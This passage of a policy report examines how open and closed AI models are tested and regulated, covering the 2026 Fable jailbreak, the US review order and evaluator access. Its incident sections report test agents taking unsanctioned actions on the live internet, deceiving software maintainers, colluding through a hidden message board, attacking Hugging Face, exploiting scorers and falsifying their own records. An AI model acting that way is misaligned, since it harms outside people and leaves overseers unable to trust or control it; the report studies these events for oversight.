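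Token limits did little to distort the comparison on short tasks. When the researchers raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used their full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. This check was useful because AISI had earlier found that recent models gain the most from larger token budgets.

Models given the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts to run. A run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone with $85 could make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with V4-Pro. If a cheap model had a 3% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt, 70 attempts would give it nearly a 90% chance of completing at least one. But extra attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same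 step, and on a real network they might alert the defenders. A tester can report results at equal tokens to show which model is more able, and at equal cost to show what an attacker on a budget could do.

As in the American tests, whether to leave safeguards on depends on what the tester wants to know. AISI's standard practice in cyber tests has been to switch off the closed models' filters, which is the right setting for finding out when an ability first exists. With the filters on, the open models might score higher on tasks that the closed ones refuse.

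Fine-tuning is the hardest condition to equalise. AISI acknowledged that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it had not tried to get the most out of them. An attacker could fine-tune GLM-5.2 for hacking, and nobody knows by how many months that would shorten the lag. OpenAI's attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss for hacking achieved little, which suggests that the error may be small, but gpt-oss was an older and weaker model. In biology, AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models worked as a safeguard, but that the safeguard might not survive fine-tuning.

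Cheating also makes scores harder to compare. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get the same score as one that solves the task as intended, so the tester has to read the transcripts and apply the same rule about shortcuts to both.

Each model's score is a lower bound on what it can do, so the difference between two scores may overstate or understate the true gap. If AISI underestimated GLM-5.2 more than Opus 4.6, the true lag is shorter than four months, and if it underestimated Opus more, the true lag is longer. AISI acknowledges that it did not tune its set-up for open models, which suggests a shorter lag, though how much shorter is unknown.

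### What the lag says about marginal risk

When an open model follows a closed one after a short lag, the marginal risk it adds can be large or small. Suppose one company releases a closed model in February and another releases an equally capable open model four months later, in June. If criminals could jailbreak the closed model from the start, they have already had its capabilities for four months, and the open model mainly adds lower cost, privacy and copies that nobody can withdraw. If the closed model's safeguards held, the open model gives criminals those capabilities for the first time.

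Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a skilled team can break them, but most criminals lack that skill. Estimating marginal risk would require knowing how many criminals could break a given closed model and how much effort it would take, as well as the lag.

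NTIA's stricter test would also compare GLM-5.2 with existing open models such as V4-Pro, which got through much less of the simulated network.

AISI described the lag mainly as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses, much as NTIA had treated it as time for officials to prepare. The lag only helps if defenders get early access to the closed model and use it, and if they can install the fixes in time, but some organisations take longer than seven months to replace an old system.

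The lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability between open and closed models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open models can if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven. If progress in closed models has since sped up, open models could stay four months behind and still fall further behind in ability. The difference in ability could grow even while the lag shrinks, although there would still be less warning before open models reached any given level.

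### When testing itself does damage

To measure what a model can do, evaluators often remove its safeguards and give it a hard target. In the summer of 2026, this practice led several models to act against real people and systems.

On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, explained that the institute had been testing seven models on two cyber ranges, in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents had gone beyond the exercise and taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One of them spotted the code and rejected it.

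AISI found no real-world harm from the agent's actions, but said some had limited effects outside the test. It ended the runs within an hour of the alert and later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the people it had contacted. The institute admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse outcomes.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. These figures are not strong evidence that Mythos 5 is far more dangerous. Some agents used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. AISI said that it could not tell how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions, and it was unsure when the agent understood that its targets were real.

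The institute accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there, and it had not monitored the runs in real time. Errors in the instructions for some runs also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent by the intended route. But the agent sometimes behaved the same way even when it had everything it needed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely for the AISI case, since the report exposed the institute's own mistakes and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules.

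Anthropic's incidents came from a different kind of mistake. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside evaluations. Anthropic later counted four, all in cybersecurity tests that a single evaluation partner had built. The partner's set-up told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In AISI's case the connection was intentional. (OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during another test that July.)

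Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models themselves. Its preliminary view was that Claude may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and that it was willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate them from the internet by default, check that each task is solvable, state the limits of the exercise in the prompt, and monitor the model in real time with the means to stop it.

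These are sensible precautions, and AISI adopted similar ones. They also give a developer more say over how outsiders test its models. Anthropic can now ask a tester to change its set-up for good safety reasons, and an outsider may find it hard to tell that request from one that happens to make a test easier to pass. An independent standard for safe testing would reduce the problem, because neither the developer nor the tester would set the terms alone.

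No developer can impose such conditions on people who download an open model. A university group could connect one to the internet without filters or monitoring and give it an impossible task. The open models that AISI has tested are less capable than Mythos 5, which limits the danger for now. But the lag study suggests that the gap is only months.

The new precautions may also lower scores, because a model that can't download a tool from the internet may do worse than one that can. Results from the stricter ranges may therefore not be comparable with older ones. AISI has already moved one line of testing entirely into simulation, where there are no longer any real targets. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in these tests more often than the company's previous models had.

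### Joint tests with other governments

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Governments with such institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI has separate agreements with the American and Australian institutes and with the German government.

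The UK institute's closest testing partner has been the US institute. The two agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together, and by the end of that year they had published joint pre-release evaluations of two closed models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Kimi K3 assessment extended this cooperation to a Chinese open model, though no Chinese body took part.

The wider network has used joint tests mainly to improve testing methods. The 2025 exercise to which Kenya contributed covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The fraud and leaks tests were in nine languages and examined models both as agents and as judges of other agents' behaviour. The participants cared more about finding problems in the tests than about which model did best, so they did not rank open and closed models.

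That work may be more useful than another ranking, because a test that gives different results in English and Kiswahili, or with a different model as judge, is a poor basis for comparing developers. The network's members continued to work on common practice at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, but the network has no power to obtain closed models. Each institute depends on its own agreements with developers, and for the leading American models those agreements can depend on the White House.

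## The American dispute of summer 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on one of them. Over the following weeks, officials discussed curbs on Chinese open models, more than 200 companies signed a letter defending open weights, and Anthropic replied by calling for mandatory tests of both open and closed models. By August the government had a programme for reviewing new models, which reportedly excluded open ones.

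### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. The public version had extra safeguards. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) explains that the older Opus 4.8 answered requests that touched on hacking, biology or chemistry in Fable's place.

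Three days later Amazon alerted senior White House officials to a jailbreak. That afternoon Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the American government, the UK institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards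 for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

This is a reasonable marginal-risk argument for a closed model, with other public models as the baseline, but it relies on Anthropic's own tests and covers only part of the question. The finding that weaker models can find the same flaws is about capability. The government also needed to know whether the same technique would work on harder tasks that only Fable could do, which a demonstration on easy flaws can't show. An impartial tester could have tried the technique on easy and hard tasks, with several models, and published a summary. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published anything like this.

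The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in most cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the company also promised the government earlier access to its models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

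Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Talk of curbs on Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July drew officials' attention to open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing an Axios report of 20 July, says officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. In the previous year, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence.

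Many of the complaints were about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Officials accused Chinese companies of using it to copy American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet. The same article reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that critics, including administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture.

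Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had already made that charge in detail in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026). He accused Anthropic of leading a political campaign against Chinese models while sharing little technical evidence of what their developers had done, and argued that a ban would make Anthropic's business more secure. He also argued that if Anthropic's models were as dangerous as the company claimed, it should be able to stop outsiders from extracting their abilities through its API, or not offer them there.

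Anthropic has an obvious interest, which it admitted in 2024, but supporters of open weights have interests too. Lambert himself wrote that Microsoft and Meta have business reasons to publish models, because free models increase demand for other things they sell. His complaint about evidence is harder to answer, since outsiders can't judge an accusation of distillation if the accuser keeps the usage records to itself.

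Lambert predicted on 12 July that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully more capable than GLM-5.2 or GPT-5.5.

### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed somewhat later. Google, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral also signed. The signatories therefore include leading sellers of closed models, companies that sell chips or cloud computing, and companies that build products on open models.

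Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement in reply.

| Question | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ban open weights? | No | No; a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop criminals |
| What are the benefits? | Wider access, more competition, more control for customers | Largely the same, though he sees more competition "at least for some use cases" |
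| What is the special risk? | The developer loses control, and altered copies are hard to trace | Guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply, and nobody can withdraw the weights |
| Does openness help defenders? | Yes, because more people can find flaws and build safeguards | Not necessarily; it may help attackers more |
| What should be done about distillation? | Leave the ordinary technique alone and deal with unlawful copying through targeted measures | Use targeted measures to stop industrial-scale operations |
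| What should the government do? | Fund computing power, datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions | Keep advanced chips from China, deter large-scale distillation, and require safety tests |

Despite their dispute, both sides oppose a general ban and accept that a developer can't take back published weights.

The signatories and Amodei disagree most about defence. The signatories, thinking of cybersecurity, argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks, and that many teams examining an open model will find problems that one company would miss. Amodei's main example was biology, where he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver.

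Both could be right about their own example. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. However, the Stimson Center, which favours openness, notes that Mythos is very good at finding software vulnerabilities but does not solve the problem of patching them, and that the existing system already struggles with the number of reports.

### Tests for every capable model

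Amodei wanted the law to require safety tests for every "sufficiently capable" model before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological attacks and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thought testing should determine whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. The same rule would apply to Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had also supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and public reports on the results. OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement, according to Axios.

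Amodei did not say who would run the federal tests, how capable a model must be to need one, or what result would count as a pass. The passing standard matters most because, as with Anthropic's 2024 proposal, a developer's filters and account controls might let a closed model pass, while an equally capable open model would fail. The same rule would apply to both, but it would keep the most capable open models off the market.

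*Open Questions On Open Weights*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the statement ambiguous for this reason. Amodei praised open models that lack dangerous capabilities, but Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei did mention new training methods, developed by Anthropic and AE Studio, that might make open models safer. If the effects of those methods last after fine-tuning, an open model could pass a strict test. Otherwise, Lambert's claim that Anthropic is in effect asking for a ban is wrong about the company's stated position but close to right about the most capable models.

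Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. A developer anywhere can publish weights, and people everywhere can download them, so an American test would leave Americans exposed to whatever other countries allowed. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it has the same interest in preventing them. Lambert, on the other side of the dispute, also wrote that only a global agreement could set an upper limit on open models.

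Amodei wants China's help with testing while denying it advanced chips, which may make that agreement harder to get. Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown University lecturer writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks the two countries can work together on narrow, technical risks despite their trade disputes, as they already do against child abuse networks and online fraud. Someone would still have to vouch for the test results, and Beijing has little reason to trust the US institute.

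### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order behind the federal review programme on 2 June, a week before Fable came out. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

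They also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come before the public release, although some press reports described a 30-day review before public release. The order rules out using these provisions to create compulsory licensing or preclearance.

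The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead this work. The Commerce Department is consulted through NIST, and the order does not name the US institute. The order falls well short of the testing that Amodei wants because it covers only cyber abilities. A model could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon and still not qualify for review.

Officials presented the framework to leading companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. They had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The measuring process and its threshold are also secret. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right asked officials to publish the framework, and that most open-source developers had not been shown it in advance.

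Secrecy makes sense for a hacking test, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as assessors. These centres take no money from AI developers, but they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

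Whether the programme is really voluntary is also in dispute. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early. An official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had recently written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. After what happened to Fable, a developer would have reason to hesitate before declining a voluntary review.

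The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, warns that major developers could refuse to take part, that narrow criteria could miss important models, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would give hackers a new target.

### Why the review left out open models

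The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion of open models came with the August framework, so the public knows about it only from people who were told what the framework contains. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies that Chinese open models would not be subject to testing. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American reports, says the framework also excludes American open models, though officials might review open models later if their abilities increased sharply. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) likewise describes the exclusion as applying "at least for now".

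The White House did not explain to CNN why it excluded open models from review. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said publicly that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The administration likely excluded open models to keep the United States competitive with China, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. MacCarthy partly credits a lobbying campaign against bans on open models, run by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He thinks the campaign overshot by also helping to free those models from review.

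There is a fair practical case for leaving open models out. A voluntary American programme has little influence over Chinese developers, and the government can test their weights after release. Evaluators who check a model's refusals would also learn little about copies that people have retrained. And if the government banned a model that failed, people abroad could keep using it while American businesses and researchers lost access.

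MacCarthy answers the last two points by arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, though closed developers have ways to limit this. A better answer is that the review would measure capability, which matters whether or not the safeguards survive. MacCarthy also cites an open Chinese model that, with its guardrails removed, answered a question about making poliovirus to start a pandemic. The example doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

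He thinks a ban could be enforced better than critics suppose, because most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented cloud servers, and American law can reach both. An April estimate by Lambert lends this some support. He guessed that running an open model on the scale of Mythos might take about 100 advanced Nvidia chips and cost around $10,000 a day, and few individuals have that equipment at home. A foreign government or well-funded criminals could still obtain it, and smaller models need much less.

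The argument for exclusion is weakest for American open models. Meta disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from review for that reason. If anything, the planned release makes an early review more urgent. The government can also ask Meta for access because Meta, unlike Moonshot, is an American company.

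Critics of regulation also have reason to doubt the exemption. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* warns the government against favouring one kind of AI over another, and a review limited to closed models favours open ones. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that reviewing only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had suggested at a meeting in June that exemptions for open models should depend on their capabilities. A rule based on capability would exempt small models of both kinds, but not the strongest open ones.

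In early December 2026 the exclusion apparently still stands. The White House has not announced any extension of the review to open models.

### Lambert's forecast and his three questions

Lambert expected a ban within six months, by mid-January 2027, and so far it has not come. Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 in the British and American institutes' hacking tests, but Washington did not block Kimi K3. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the Commerce Department had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation.

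According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were considering a milder measure in November that would make companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The administration had also acted on Amodei's request about chips. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), new rules that month required overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users.

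One obstacle to a ban is how many Americans now use these models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, 60% of American usage in August went to open models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a congressional report that Uren reviewed in November in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). The report also found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. It warned of growing security risks from Chinese models but added that ordinary security evaluations might not detect them. Uren thought this warning was vague because it could apply to any AI system. The models' defenders also cannot rebut it with test results if the tests might miss the risks.

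Lambert had asked for better evidence in April, when Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview prompted calls to restrict open models. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* ends with three questions for further study:

1. How can researchers measure cyber abilities across open and closed models, and do open ones really stay only 6 to 9 months behind?
2. How can outsiders independently measure what Mythos and Project Glasswing have done for cybersecurity?
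3. If open models are keeping up and Mythos does little for defence, how can governments monitor, and if necessary regulate, specific abilities of open models?

The UK institute's July study answered much of the first question. It found that the two open models it tested were roughly 4 to 7 months behind, which gives defenders less time than Lambert assumed. The study measured attacks, so it did not address the second question. Answering that would require records of which flaws Glasswing's members found, how many they fixed and how fast, and the companies hold those records. The third question is partly about policy. The NSA's classified process could provide some of the monitoring, but the August framework applies that process to closed models.

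### Which disagreements a test could settle

Impartial testing could resolve some of this dispute, and the summer's arguments suggest what to test.

| Dispute | A test that would help | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous was the Fable jailbreak? | Try it on easy and hard tasks, and compare other models | How many criminals would have used it |
| How capable are the best open models? | Test them after fine-tuning by skilled attackers | Whether real attackers would do better |
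| Can safeguards on open weights last? | Let outside teams try to remove them | Whether future methods will succeed |
| How far behind are open models? | Test both kinds repeatedly on the same tasks | Whether the lag will hold |
| Does openness help defenders more than attackers? | Track attacks, discoveries and repairs after each release | What would have happened without the release |

The last of these will take the longest to answer. A laboratory can compare how well two models find flaws, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on how quickly hospitals and small businesses install fixes. The answer may become clear only after the weights have been public for some time.

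Other disagreements would survive perfect measurement. One is how cautious to be about a release that nobody can undo. Suppose a safety test delays a model by a month and costs people benefits worth $B$. Let $p$ be the chance that the model would cause a disaster of size $H$, $d$ the chance that the test catches the problem, and $r$ the share of the harm that would occur before the developer could withdraw the model. The test is worth the delay if

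$$p \times d \times r \times H > B$$

Suppose $p$ is 1% and $d$ is 50%. For an open model, $r$ is close to 1, so testing justifies a month's delay only if the disaster would be at least 200 times as bad as the delay. If a closed developer could withdraw its model after a fifth of the harm, the disaster would have to be 1,000 times as bad. The same test therefore prevents five times as much expected harm for the open model. Testers can improve the estimates of $p$, $d$ and $r$, but people will still disagree about how to weigh a month of cheaper medicine or software against a small chance of a pandemic.

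Alexander would rather wait. He expects the first harm from misused open models to be limited, such as an expensive wave of hacking, and thinks governments will then act quickly. He thinks campaigners who demand a ban before then would use up their political influence and fail. He admits that biological attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that a very large attack might come without a smaller one as a warning. A ban at that point would also come too late to stop the open model that caused the disaster.

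People also disagree about who should hold power over AI. The signatories fear that a few closed developers will become single points of failure for critical technology. The Stimson Center adds that governments can use model reviews and export controls to punish companies they dislike. Alexander thinks open weights let people own their tools instead of depending on a corporation's permission. Someone who holds any of these views could accept every result of a safety test and still want the weights published. Amodei worries more about authoritarian states gaining the strongest models, and he thinks that danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open.

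Testing also cannot determine who has the authority to stop a release. In June the Commerce Department stopped Fable with an export order. The June executive order lets the NSA's director decide which models qualify for review but gives nobody the power to block a model that does badly. Developers still decide whether to release open models. Rasser and Anthropic both want Congress to settle the matter by statute, but for different reasons. Rasser objected to an unpredictable process that covered only closed models, and Anthropic objected to an order that took its product away from everyone within hours.

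## METR, embedded evaluators and access to closed companies

METR, which reviewed OpenAI's method for gpt-oss, mainly measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. In June 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek models and of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. It could do this without either company's help because the weights were public. METR's website labels each evaluation report either as a partnership or as having no company involvement. By November 2026 it listed 15 reports. Three, all on Chinese open-weight models, had no company involvement. The other twelve were partnerships and covered closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

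METR says it sometimes tests models after release without the developer's involvement, but it needs a partnership to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off. It has made little use of the greater freedom that open weights offer. Its list includes no open model after June 2025, perhaps because it concentrates on the most capable systems.

### What each kind of access can show

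*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what an evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. The table draws mostly on this paper.

| Access | What it lets an evaluator claim | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the public service | What ordinary users get with the safeguards on | Whether a poor result reflects low ability or a refusal |
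| Queries with safeguards off | A better estimate of ability, and of how much the safeguards do | Abilities that the evaluator's prompts failed to bring out |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers | Whether the model could not do a task, refused it, or held back | Whether the trace shows what really drove the answer |
| Fine-tuning | A firmer upper estimate of what an attacker could get | Whether attackers have better methods |
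| Weights and internal activity | Hidden behaviour that questions alone can miss | How the company trains and uses the model |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the company's claims about its own practices hold up | Whatever the company did not show |

Greater access can make some measurements more precise. Suppose a model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question on a dangerous topic 30% of the time, without reasoning first. An evaluator who asks it 100 times will measure that rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the developer reveals the probability the model gives to each possible next token, the evaluator can get the rate from a single query.

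Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. AL1 lets evaluators query the model and gives them minimal information, which they think might be enough for a small update or a low-risk model. AL2 adds fine-tuning, limited access to the model's internals and much more information, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in capability or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result.

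Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. An evaluator who sees token probabilities may work out a model's size and architecture, and one with still more access might reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by letting evaluators work on the premises or through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Banks and drug companies already admit inspectors under comparable controls.

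An open model does not fit neatly on this scale. METR had DeepSeek's weights and as much time as it wanted, which is more than AL3 guarantees, but it had no access before release and no inside information about the training data or DeepSeek's own tests. A partner of OpenAI may get early access and confidential briefings while seeing much less of the model itself. Each kind of access can support claims that the other can't, so a report on both open and closed models should state all three parts of the evaluator's access to each model.

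### Taking the developer's word

In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in partnership with OpenAI. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes (with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours). It concluded that over the next six months, models on this trend were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on their own as rogue copies.

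Test scores alone could not support that conclusion. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities, or had a better set of tools for it that METR never saw, the estimate would be too low. So METR asked for assurances. OpenAI stated that:

- nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities;
- training had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning;
- OpenAI had shared any technique it knew to improve performance drastically;
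- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.

METR assumed these statements from OpenAI were true without verifying them. It published a summary of them, so readers can at least see where its conclusion depends on them. An evaluator of an open model would have no such statements but could investigate some of the same questions, for instance by fine-tuning the model to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

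Evaluators can reach a very different result if they have detailed records of a model's actions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the model exploited the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR estimated the model's long-task score at 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it dropped them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. An evaluator who saw only passes and fails would have reported the highest one without knowing about the exploits.

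METR takes no payment for these evaluations, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. It relies on donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. A developer therefore can't threaten METR's income directly, but it can still decline to invite METR back.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

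Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at the company's expense, according to readers on the forum LessWrong who quoted the full report while discussing Greenblatt (2026).

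OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone in an isolated environment. The people who built the test estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. On 8 July an agent stuck on such a task set up an unsanctioned message board, and over the following days about 1,200 agents used it to help each other cheat. Within four hours they found a general way to produce the answers. They then spent days trying to fool an automatic scorer because they mistakenly predicted it could fail them for cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and about 700 agents joined. An unreleased internal model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced roughly 5%.

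Before these findings, observers had thought that one or two agents carried out the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The first reports had also described it as a theft of test solutions, but the motive that appeared most often in the agents' reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The investigators needed the raw reasoning to find this out, since a list of stolen files would have fitted either motive. They also found that the agents rarely seemed intent on deceiving people, although many tried to alter their own records to fool the scorer. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, mostly small experiments that were easy to spot.

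The limits were severe, and the investigators stated most of them in their report:

- The work concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May and went on to compromise its own systems after 13 July.
- The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's planned repairs were all outside the agreed scope.
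- The investigators could not put questions to the internal model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They had so much to read that they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the events. They could not rule out that it had lied to them.

The last problem may get worse as incidents grow. Some readers asked whether the investigators could have used another developer's model. A capable open-weight model would suit the job because it could run on OpenAI's own computers, without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, and would have no connection to the agents under investigation. It might still be too lenient towards another AI, but the investigators could at least compare its findings with Sol's.

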